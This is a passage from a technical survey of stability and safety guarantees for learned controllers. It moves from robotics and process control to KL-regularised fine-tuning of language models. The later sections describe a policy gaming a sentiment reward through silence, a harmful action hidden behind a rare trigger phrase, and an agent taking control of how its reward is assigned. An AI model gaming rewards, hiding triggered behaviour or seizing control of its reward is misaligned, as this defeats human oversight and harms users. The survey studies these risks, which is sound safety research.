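On a simulated distillation column that differed from the design model, the squared error was 0.646 with the ordinary controller, 0.286 with a robust one and 0.243 with the robust controller plus learning. Learning without the boxes eventually performed just as well, but training was less safe because the column went through periods of instability.

Jin and Lavaei object that recalculating the box quickly becomes intractable as the network grows. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, criticise the boxes for allowing only small updates. They replace the box with a larger convex set defined by a matrix inequality, and move the weights to the nearest point in that set after each learning step. Every policy in the set brings the system back to its target at a guaranteed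 exponential rate. Their method needs a model of the system, though for nonlinear systems partial knowledge is enough.

### Projecting each update onto a sampled safe region

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, replace the matrix inequality with test runs. Their base policy has a Lyapunov function V that is known to fall at every step within a region Ω. They add a neural network whose final layers start at zero, so the combined policy is initially identical to the base policy. They switch the network off very close to the target to prevent a steep correction from destabilising the target itself.

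At every state in Ω, the combined policy's command must stay within the actuator's limits, the next state must lie in Ω, and V must fall by at least a chosen fraction 1 − s of the fall guaranteed under the base policy. The correction may therefore use up a share s of the base policy's stabilising effect, so s measures the correction's authority. In the scalar example with V = |x|, the base policy removes 0.5|x| per step, so the correction may push outwards by at most 0.5s|x|.

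Each condition becomes a safety score that is zero or negative when the policy meets it. One training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes an ordinary learning step, shortened if necessary so that the weights move no farther than a distance r.
2. It runs the policy with the proposed weights and records the safety scores.
3. Using this proposal and other recent ones, it looks for the combination closest to the proposed update for which an upper bound on every score is at most zero.
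4. It shortens the result if the training loss would not fall enough, then tests the new policy. If a score is positive, it makes the upper bound more cautious and tries again.

The upper bound relies on a *smoothness constant* ℓ for each score, which limits how far the score can depart from a straight line as the weights change. Suppose the current score is −0.2 and an update of length 1 would raise it to 0.3. If the program takes a fraction f of that update, the bound on the new score is

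−0.2 + 0.5f + (ℓ/2)(f² + f)

With ℓ = 0.2 the program can apply 32 percent of the update, and with ℓ = 1 only 18 percent. Interpolating linearly between the two scores would have allowed 40 percent.

The true smoothness constants of a neural policy are unknown, so the program estimates them from recent updates. Step 4 tests each new policy before accepting it, which limits the harm from a wrong estimate. An estimate that is too low leads to extra test runs, and one that is too high slows learning. As long as the program keeps finding updates that pass, every accepted policy is safe on the tests. The distance r limits only a single update, so the weights can drift far from their starting point over many updates.

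Step 2 runs each proposed policy before anyone knows whether it is safe, including policies that are later rejected. On real equipment, this could cause the accident the method is meant to prevent, so the tests should be run in a simulator. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the simulator models the real equipment.

### Two tests with a bad teacher

Cao, Borrelli and Joa first trained a network to fit the curve sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, limits that the curve exceeds in places. The program checked the output at 64 evenly spaced points. The network learned to follow the curve within these limits and to level off where the curve went past them. When they replaced the projection with a penalty for violations, the network's output still exceeded the limits.

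In the second test, the policy pushed an object along a line, with limits on its position, speed and command. The network learned to imitate an aggressive and erratic teacher that failed to stabilise the object from a substantial part of the state space. After 16 rounds of training, the policy behaved more like the teacher but could still bring the object to rest from the states that the base policy could handle.

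These tests show that the projection can reject harmful updates. They are much weaker evidence that it allows useful ones, because copying a bad teacher more closely does not improve control. Cao, Borrelli and Joa name conservativeness as the main limitation but do not measure how much it reduces performance. The method is conservative in at least two ways. As a score approaches zero, the permitted step in any direction that raises it shrinks towards zero. The program can also only combine updates it has already tried, so it may miss a safe direction that would help.

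### Large networks and loose slope bounds

The matrix inequality of Jin and Lavaei grows with the numbers of measurements and commands but not with the size of the network. The network's size matters when the engineer has to bound the network's slope. The simplest bound is the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input, and it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two signals and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a signal by a factor of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave every signal unchanged, so the true slope is 1. If the certified limit is 1.2, rescaling the layers to bring the bound down to 1.2 reduces the true slope to 0.3, a quarter of what the certificate allows.

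Tighter bounds take more computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP, a matrix-inequality method, as the least conservative of the polynomial-time methods, but one that scales badly to deep and wide networks. Exact methods take exponential time, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026).

Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, measured how much these choices matter by comparing a full test that includes every neuron, a small-gain test that reduces the network to one slope bound, and a new test that keeps more information about how the network and the system interact. The new test's main inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the number of layers. The table gives the lowest gain bound provable with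 each test. The first three columns are for an artificial one-variable system and networks with 50 neurons per layer, and the last is for a simulated spacecraft docking with a neural correction added to a standard controller.

| Test | 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.15 |
| New | 6.51 | 6.49 | 6.92 | 1.23 |
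| Small-gain | 7.40 | 7.35 | 7.61 | 1.79 |

On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full test worked at 60 layers but not at 80. It was feasible for the spacecraft's correction because that network had only 514 neurons. But the test certifies one fixed set of weights, so a network that keeps learning would need a new test after every update. An engineer could instead train first and test afterwards. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proposes a test that accepts a trained controller only if a matrix inequality holds, however the controller was trained. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020), Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues found that enforcing the small-gain condition during training could make the controller perform poorly, while a matrix-inequality test after training gave better performance with a local guarantee.

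Even an exact slope bound can reduce performance, because the best policy may be steeper than the limit. In an example from *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021), performance without disturbances improved as the limit rose to 0.51, then stopped changing because the learned policy had reached the optimal one. Below that value, a tighter limit made the policy more robust to disturbances but worse without them.

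### Between the sampled states

The stability theorem of Cao, Borrelli and Joa requires the three conditions to hold at every state in Ω, but their program checks only a hand-picked set of critical scenarios. In their curve-fitting test, the 64 points are about 0.095 apart and the target curve has a slope of up to 11. A network that steep could meet the limit of 1.4 at two neighbouring points and still reach 1.92 between them. A smooth curve would usually exceed the limit by much less, but checking the samples alone cannot rule out a value as high as 1.92.

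A bound on the slope can extend a guarantee from the sampled points to the points between them. If the engineer knows that the slope never exceeds 11, keeping the output within 0.88 at the sampled points proves that it stays within 1.4 everywhere. With a grid ten times finer, the output could reach about 1.35 at the sampled points. The same approach works for the fall in V, provided the engineer can also bound how quickly V and the system's response change with the state. However, the number of points soon becomes a problem as variables are added. With 64 values for each variable, the two-variable object on a line needs 4,096 points, and the docking spacecraft, with four variables, needs almost 17 million.

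*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead uses a solver that checks a whole region of states at once, and a separate proof for a small ball around the target. The solver has most difficulty near the edge of that ball. Another option is a statistical guarantee, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026). Confidence that the loop is stable rises with the number and length of the recorded trajectories, but any finite number leaves some probability that it is unstable.

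## Corrections that respond only to prediction errors

Slope and gain limits matter because a correction that takes the state as input closes a new feedback loop. A designer can avoid the new loop by giving the correction only the *prediction error*, the difference between what the system did and what a model predicted. If the model is exact, it accounts for the correction's own effects, so they never appear in the prediction error and no new loop forms. A stable correction of any size then preserves stability.

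For linear systems, this idea dates from the 1970s. The *Youla parameterisation* starts from one stabilising controller and writes every other stabilising controller as that one plus a stable system fed with the prediction error. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several later names for similar schemes. The best known is *internal model control*, in which the controller runs a model of the system alongside the real one.

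### With an exact model

Let a disturbance w act on the scalar example, so that x' = 0.5x + c + w. A model that receives x and c predicts 0.5x + c, and the prediction error at the next step is

e' = x' − (0.5x + c) = w

The correction cancels out. Suppose c comes from a stable system Q that has gain q and receives e. Since the base loop has gain 2, a system that starts at its target satisfies

|x| ≤ 2(1 + q)|w|

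where |·| again means the size of the whole signal. This bound is finite for every q, whereas a correction that reads x directly must have a gain below 0.5.

The restriction on the input does not exclude any stabilising controller. Take the ordinary correction c = −0.3x, which gives x' = 0.2x + w. The state is then a sum of past prediction errors, each shrinking by a factor of 0.2 per step, so the same correction is

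c = −0.3(e + 0.2e₁ + 0.04e₂ + …)

where e₁ is the error one step earlier, e₂ the error two steps earlier, and so on. This is a stable system with gain 0.375. The correction c = 0.6x, by contrast, gives x' = 1.1x + w and destabilises the loop. Written in terms of prediction errors it is 0.6(e + 1.1e₁ + 1.21e₂ + …), whose coefficients grow without limit. It corresponds to an unstable Q, so a search over stable systems never reaches it.

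A theorem in Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, extends this to nonlinear systems whose full state the controller can measure. The system must be stable either by itself or under a base policy. Stability here means that if the disturbances have a finite total size over all time, so do the states and commands. The theorem has two parts:

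- If Q is stable, the closed loop is stable.
- Every controller that keeps the closed loop stable corresponds to a stable Q, namely the map from disturbances to added commands that this controller produces.

The first part follows from the cancellation above, because Q turns a finite disturbance into a finite command, and the stable base loop turns both into a finite state. The second part can fail if the base policy is not stable on its own, as with a controller that has an integral term. A stable Q is then still sufficient for stability, but some stabilising controllers may not correspond to any stable Q.

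Often the controller cannot measure every variable and has to estimate the rest with an *observer*, a model that it keeps adjusting to fit the measurements. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) shows that for linear systems the observer's error still evolves independently of the commands, because the commands enter the system and the observer in the same way and cancel out of the difference between the two.

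When a correction responds only to prediction errors, a nonlinear system can still lose *contraction*, the property that runs with the same inputs converge whatever their starting points. Barbara and colleagues give the example x' = 0.5|x| + u + w, with the reference signal omitted here. Its observer predicts from its own last estimate, so the prediction error depends on earlier commands. With a steep correction and a constant disturbance of 2, two runs from different starting points settle on different paths. Barbara and colleagues argue that learned controllers need contraction to behave predictably in conditions absent from the training data.

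The state still stays bounded, because the observer's error cannot exceed 4 in the long run whatever the correction does. In this example, the controller could also predict from the latest measurement of x, which would make the prediction error equal to w again and restore contraction.

### Model error brings the limit back

Now let the true closed-loop factor be 0.6 while the model still uses 0.5. The system follows x' = 0.6x + c + w, and the prediction error becomes

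e' = (0.6x + c + w) − (0.5x + c) = 0.1x + w

A tenth of the state has leaked into the correction's input, which closes a loop. The true base loop has gain 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5, so

|x| ≤ 2.5(|c| + |w|)

|c| ≤ q(0.1|x| + |w|)

Putting the second line into the first gives

(1 − 0.25q)|x| ≤ 2.5(1 + q)|w|

This bounds the state if q < 4. A correction with gain g that reads the state directly gives |x'| ≤ (0.6 + g)|x| + |w|, so guaranteeing a bounded state requires g < 0.4. Neither limit can be raised if the correction's direction is unknown. For example, with c = 4e and no disturbance, a state of 1 produces a prediction error of 0.1 and a correction of 0.4, so the state stays at 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

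If the true factor is a and exceeds the model's by δ, the same steps give a gain limit of (1 − a)/δ for a correction that responds to the prediction error and 1 − a for one that responds to the state.

| True factor | Model error | Largest gain on the state | Largest gain on the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no limit |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 49 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
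| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

At a true factor of 0.6, the tenfold advantage applies only to how strongly the correction can react to disturbances. A gain of 4 on a prediction error of 0.1x is a response of 0.4x, so the correction can react no more strongly to the state than before. As in the small-gain section, performance suffers well before stability fails. The bound on disturbance amplification rises from 2.5 at q = 0 to about 6.7 at q = 1, 15 at q = 2 and 40 at q = 3.

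Furieri and colleagues prove a general version. Let Δ be the difference between the real system and the model, and let F be the real system under the base policy. The loop is stable if

gain of Q < 1 / (gain of Δ × (gain of F + 1))

In the scalar example, this gives a limit of 1/(0.1 × 3.5), or about 2.9, instead of 4. The theorem is stricter because it allows for model error in the effect of commands as well as the effect of the state. If the true system were x' = 0.6x + 1.1c + w, the gain of F would be 2.75, and the theorem's limit would be about 2.7 and exact.

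As the model improves, the limit on the correction's gain rises without bound, so with a perfect model the guarantee covers every stabilising controller. Furieri and colleagues contrast this with the ordinary small-gain condition, which restricts a correction that reads the state just as much even when the model is perfect. Their condition still requires an upper bound on the model error, which they acknowledge is cumbersome to calculate for nonlinear systems. Without that bound, an engineer knows that a small enough gain is safe, but not how small it must be.

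### Stability for every setting of the weights

Training now has to search over stable systems. The methods in the previous section kept a network within its limits by rescaling its weights, projecting them or testing each update. Revay, Wang and Manchester developed the *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN), which needs none of these steps.

A REN has an internal state that serves as its memory. At each step, one matrix W combines that state, the prediction error and the outputs of the neurons to produce the next state and the correction. Many choices of W would make the network unstable, so training adjusts a list of unconstrained numbers θ instead of W itself, and a fixed formula converts any θ into a W that makes the network stable.

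The simplest example is the one-variable filter s' = as + e, which is stable if a lies strictly between −1 and 1. If the program sets a = tanh θ, every real θ gives a stable filter, so ordinary gradient descent can change θ freely. For a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), the corresponding formula builds a matrix XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any X and any positive ε, and uses its blocks to construct weights that always satisfy a stability inequality.

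The network is therefore stable with almost any cost function, even if training stops early or ends in a poor solution. The closed loop is also stable if the model is exact. If the model is wrong, the designer can use a variant of the formula that also keeps the network's gain below a chosen number, such as the 4 in the example.

The search may still miss good controllers. Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough REN can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound, but Furieri's team notes that nobody has shown this for every system that is stable in the broader sense of their theorem. RENs can also be slow because their neurons may depend on one another, which requires solving an equation at each step. Restricting one block of W to a triangular form removes that equation.

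### Vehicles, a fragile controller and an uncertain pole

Furieri and colleagues call their method *performance boosting*, because training improves behaviour over a finite period while the guarantee covers all later time. They tested it on two simulated vehicles that had to pass obstacles and each other. The base policy pulled each vehicle towards its target like a spring, so both arrived but had collisions on the way. After training from 100 starting positions, a REN with 864 parameters steered them past the obstacles without collisions. The vehicles also reached their targets when the team stopped training after 25, 50 or 75 percent of the planned rounds.

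The team then added an unconstrained REN of almost the same size to the same base policy, but this one took the state as input. The vehicles approached their targets and then moved away. The average tracking cost was 26.6, compared with 20.9 for the network that took prediction errors as input. A third method, which recalculated a collision-free command at every step, had a cost of 25.8 and sometimes left both vehicles stuck in front of the gap.

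The vehicles remained stable when their masses were 10 percent above or below the model's value. The team did not calculate the size of the model error, so this result does not show that the controller met the theorem's condition.

Barbara and colleagues compared the two kinds of input more thoroughly. One test used a classic control problem in which the best controller has almost no stability margin, so good policies are close to unstable ones. RENs given prediction errors converged smoothly to nearly optimal performance. RENs given the measurements directly never came close, and training repeatedly produced unstable policies. Some of these performed better than the base policy over the 100 seconds used for training but diverged in longer tests.

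Another test, which had a real model error, was to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. The team used a small-gain calculation to limit the network's Lipschitz bound. The resulting controller was stable over the whole range and performed almost as well as a fixed controller designed for the true mass. A conventional recurrent network without a guarantee worked for most masses but became unstable for light poles.

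The team also built a version that read the measurements but had its own small-gain guarantee. It performed far worse because an added command changed the measurements much more than it changed the prediction errors, so the certified limit on the network had to be much tighter. The difference between 0.4 and 4 in the scalar example is the same effect.

A single gain limit was also needlessly restrictive, so the team allowed the network more gain at frequencies where the uncertain system responded weakly and less where it responded strongly. Without this adjustment, training levelled off at a higher loss.

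### Base policies that are stable only near the target

The theorems above need a base policy that works from every starting point, or an observer that converges from every estimate. Robot engineers often have only a linear controller that works near a target. Furieri (2026) proves a local version for this case in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers*. Near the target, every controller that makes the state converge exponentially is the sum of a linear feedback and the output of stable learned dynamics, and every such sum makes the state converge.

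The system is dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and the controller keeps an internal copy z that follows

dz/dt = f(x) − s(x − z) + g(x)u

Subtracting the two equations gives d(x − z)/dt = s(x − z). The command u cancels, so the difference between the system and its copy decays on its own if the designer chooses a stable s. The learned part responds to this difference.

The theorem guarantees that some region of convergence exists but does not bound its size, which learning can reduce drastically. For example, in the system dx/dt = −x + x³ + c, where c is the learned correction, every start between −1 and 1 converges to 0 when c = 0. The theorem permits a correction that begins at 50 times the initial state and fades in proportion to e^(−t). With this correction, a state that starts at 0.06 rises past 1, where the cubic term exceeds the linear term, and diverges. The target is still locally stable, but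 the safe range of starting points has shrunk by a factor of more than 16.

Furieri suggests combining the method with existing techniques for estimating and enlarging the region of convergence. The theorem also assumes an exact model, and he leaves model uncertainty to future work. In a simulation where a pendulum on a cart had to avoid two obstacles, the new controller learned with fewer training episodes than two standard networks of similar size. One of these networks became unstable in one of its five training runs. The other reached a similar final cost but had no stability guarantee.

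### Large transients and hard limits

Even with an exact model and a base policy that works everywhere, a loop that is stable for every setting of the weights can have very large transients. In the scalar example, let c = 100e and let a single disturbance move the state from 0 to 1. The correction adds 100, so the next state is 100.5. The prediction error is then zero, the correction stops, and the state halves at every step, falling below 1 after seven steps. The loop is stable, but the state reaches about 100 times the limit of the safe set |x| ≤ 1.

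Safety therefore limits the correction even when stability does not. With disturbances of up to 0.1 per step, staying inside the safe set requires 0.1(1 + q) ≤ 0.5, so q can be at most 4. Furieri and colleagues' controller also treats the starting state as its first prediction error. From x = 1, the next state can then be as large as 0.5 + q, so q can be at most 0.5 even without disturbances, the same limit as at the start of the small-gain section.

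The team's vehicle experiments show the same gap. When they added a rule that neither vehicle should overshoot its target by more than 0.1 in the vertical direction, the trained controller broke it 67 percent of the time. Retraining with a penalty for violations reduced this to 5 percent, a large improvement but still far too high for a hard limit.

Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, replace the penalty with a more systematic procedure. The program keeps a copy of each simulated trajectory and repeats three steps:

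1. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cost and bring the simulated trajectories closer to the copies.
2. It moves the copies to the nearest trajectories that satisfy the limits on states and commands.
3. It records the remaining gap, which increases the pressure to close it in the next round.

The loop is stable after every round, because the weights still define a stable network. The limits hold on the training trajectories only if the gap closes completely, and the team has no proof that it will. Even then, a new disturbance could cause a violation. In their simulations, the procedure produced smaller violations than a penalty did, but it also made the behaviour more cautious.

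Capping the added command gives a firmer guarantee. The controller in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) clips the network's output to a fixed range before adding it to the base command. The team designs the base policy and an invariant set together, treating the clipped correction as a bounded disturbance. If the system starts inside that set, it satisfies the limits on commands and outputs at every step, for any stable network that training produces. The cap alone would keep the state in the set, as with the amplitude-limited residuals described earlier. Feeding the network only prediction errors also makes the system converge, because the correction fades once the disturbances do.

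A larger cap also leaves less actuator capacity for the base policy. Suppose the actuator in the scalar example can deliver commands between −1 and 1. The base policy needs 0.7|x|, so a cap of r leaves it enough capacity only while |x| ≤ (1 − r)/0.7. This limit on |x| falls from 1.43 at r = 0 to 0.83 at r = 0.417. If r is above 0.417, the correction can push the state past the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds. Ravasio and colleagues also report that a larger cap generally improves performance, but too large a cap can leave an invariant set too small to be useful.

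They tested the method on a simulated process that neutralises acid by adding an alkaline solution. The base policy had to keep the pH between 5.94 and 9.13, and the team trained the correction to avoid acidic deviations in particular, because these do more environmental harm. The commands stayed within their limits, and acidic deviations were 7.9 percent smaller than with a correction trained on ordinary tracking error. This comparison does not show how much the correction improved on the base policy alone. The proof applies to a neural-network model fitted to simulator data. It covers the process itself only if the assumed bound on disturbances is large enough to include the model's errors as well.

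## A KL penalty towards an imitation of a trusted policy

The limits in the previous sections apply to commands that have a size, such as a torque. A language model's output has no comparable size. The model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, so the correction's authority is how far they may depart from the base policy's. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*:

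KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(y) · ln(new(y)/base(y))

The sum runs over all possible responses y. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the two policies are identical. For a whole response, it equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

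average reward − β · KL(new ‖ base)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain, the penalty is mainly there to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, by keeping the new policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

### What a given divergence allows

*Pinsker's inequality* gives a general guarantee. If harm is the probability of some bad event, or any score between 0 and 1, then

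added harm ≤ √(KL/2)

A budget of 0.02 nats therefore allows at most 10 percentage points of added harm, and halving that limit requires cutting the budget to a quarter. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

The inequality ignores how rare the event was to begin with. If the base policy takes a harmful action in a share p of episodes, raising that share to q costs at least

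q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table gives this cost for an action that the base policy takes once in a million episodes.

| Share of episodes with the harmful action | Cost in nats | Cost per token over 1,000 tokens | Pinsker's limit at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.0000059 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.000082 | 20% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.00106 | 73% |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.0062 | none |
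| 100% | 13.8 | 0.0138 | none |

Taking the action every time multiplies its probability by a million but gives a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Chi-squared divergence increases far more for large ratios. If the base probability is exactly zero, the KL divergence is infinite, so any finite limit on it rules out the action.

A KL penalty is weaker than a KL budget because it does not cap the divergence. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each response's base probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient, and normalises. Suppose β is 0.1, one response has a base probability of one in a million, and all other responses earn the same reward. The policy gives that response in 2 percent of episodes if its reward is 1 higher than the others', and in 99.8 percent if it is 2 higher.

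### Longer horizons weaken the bound

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended this kind of guarantee to systems that act over many steps. Their method keeps an expected total cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit d. A cost t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Each update may move the policy by at most δ nats, averaged over the states that the previous policy visits, and the new policy must meet the cost limit according to an estimate from the previous policy's data. Its true cost is then at most

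d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. The horizon appears twice because costs add up over time and because changed actions lead to states where the old data are a poor guide.

With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the excess over a horizon of 10 steps is at most 1.3, compared with a maximum total cost of 10. Over 100 steps, the bound is 140, which is more than the maximum total cost of 100. To keep the bound the same over a horizon ten times as long, δ would have to be about ten thousand times smaller. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a newer bound with the same dependence on the horizon, and notes that both bounds leave out errors in estimating the costs.

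The excess does not build up over successive updates if each one meets the estimated limit, because each starts from a new estimate of the cost. The policy can still drift a long way, however, and the guarantee covers only the harms the designer included in the cost.

Developers usually train language models without a discount, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces this factor with the response length, but the resulting bound is still weak for long responses. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers a response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token. The classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is then 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's best KL-based bound is 8.2, even if the divergence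 over the whole response is only 0.01 nats.

These bounds measure how far to trust an estimate made from old samples, which is a harder problem than safety requires us to solve. To bound added harm, we can apply Pinsker's inequality directly to the whole response. At 0.0001 nats per token, 4,096 tokens add up to at most 0.41 nats, which allows at most 45 percentage points of added harm. If the total is known to be 0.01 nats, the limit is 7 points. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for a cumulative budget, with tighter limits on early tokens because all later tokens depend on them.

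An average over prompts can hide a large change. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a small total divergence does not limit the divergence in a rare context. Suppose fine-tuning makes the harmful action certain, a divergence of 13.8 nats, but only after a phrase that occurs in one conversation in 100,000. The average divergence is then about 0.00014 nats, but a user who knows the phrase can trigger the action every time.

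### The imitation guarantee runs the wrong way

So far the base policy has been the trusted policy itself. For a language model, it is usually an imitation of people, trained on text they wrote. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference matters a lot. They assume only that the people can be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes at issue.

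Training the imitation makes KL(trusted ‖ imitation) small, and the developer then limits KL(new ‖ imitation) during reinforcement learning. Safety depends on KL(new ‖ trusted), and keeping both of these small does not bound it, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

Suppose people never take a harmful action, but the imitation takes it once in a million episodes. KL(trusted ‖ imitation) is then 0.000001 nats, so the imitation is almost perfect by the measure used to train it. But KL(new ‖ trusted) is infinite even before fine-tuning, because the new policy sometimes does what people never do. Fine-tuning can then make the action certain with a KL(new ‖ imitation) of 13.8 nats. If the developer could measure KL(new ‖ trusted) instead, any finite limit on it would rule the action out.

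The order of the two policies matters because KL divergence averages over the actions of the first. People never take the harmful action, so it never appears in the training data, and giving it a small probability barely increases the imitation's training loss.

### Why more data barely helps

To test whether a better imitation would close this gap, Cohen and colleagues analyse the most favourable case, an ideal imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*, which no computer can run exactly. The imitator starts with every computable hypothesis about how people act, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit in the hypothesis's program, and updates the weights as it observes people's actions.

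Their main theorem concerns an event that happens for the first time. After it happens, some policy earns almost the highest achievable expected reward, yet stays close to the imitator. The proof has four steps:

1. For every program that predicts people's actions, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then follows a reward-maximising policy.
2. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These describe the event, the reward function, how close to the maximum the policy must come, and a fixed amount of code for the search.
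3. The original and the variant have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The variants together keep at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximising policy gives it. Following that policy costs at most Δ ln 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

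If Δ were 20 bits, the share would be about one in a million and the KL divergence 13.9 nats, almost the same as in the earlier example. A policy can also copy the imitator exactly until the event happens, which adds no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, "step one trillion" takes hardly more code to describe than "step one billion", so there is always a simple new event ahead. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

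The theorem does not show that every practical budget fails. Nobody has calculated the fixed amount of code, which Cohen and colleagues describe as small. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee a dangerous policy only at a budget of about 690 nats, far above the 10 and 20 nats used in their experiment. However, an allowance of 0.01 nats per token reaches 690 nats after 69,000 tokens, which a long-running agent could easily produce. The simplest new event might also lie so far in the future that a particular system never encounters it.

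The harm also depends on the assumption that nearly maximal reward is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it. If the reward perfectly described what people want, they would welcome a policy that maximised it.

They also show that replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event, would be worse. A limit of 10 percentage points would let the new policy take an action in a tenth of episodes that the trusted policy never takes. Under such a limit, only actions that maximise the imperfect reward become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect.

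### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether a real model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, not fine-tuned as an assistant, wrote the student's lines. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the same Mixtral model as its base policy, wrote the teacher's lines. The teacher earned more reward the more positive a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

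The team first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a suitable strength. Once the policy discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the policy from learning anything. The team therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. It discarded one of the 10-nat runs because that policy had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

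The trained teachers often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so mutual silence was a quick and reliable way to collect reward. The 20-nat policy used much of its KL budget on the first few empty lines. The base model then predicted more empty lines from the pattern, so continued silence added little KL. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. The 10-nat policy could not stay silent for the whole episode, but it still used most of its budget moving towards silence.

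GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First policy judged better | First policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The team also doubled the episode length but kept the total budget the same, which halved the budget per token. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with a total budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation.

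Cohen and colleagues argue that the new policy is further from real people than from the imitation. A KL budget of 10 nats lets the new policy always do something that the imitation does in only about one episode in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. That is plausible, but they could not measure how people would behave in this setting. The experiment also did not involve an unprecedented event or a policy capable of planning to take control. It supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can redirect an imitation, within a small KL budget, towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

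### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy replaces the imitation with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, the person chooses the action instead.

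A parameter α controls how unlikely a hypothesis can be and still belong to the set. If α is less than a fraction f of the starting weight of the true hypothesis, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − f. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does, so

KL(new ‖ trusted) ≤ KL(new ‖ pessimistic imitator)

Safety requires this order. Any KL budget measured from the imitator now also holds when measured from the trusted person, and an action the person would never take has probability zero.

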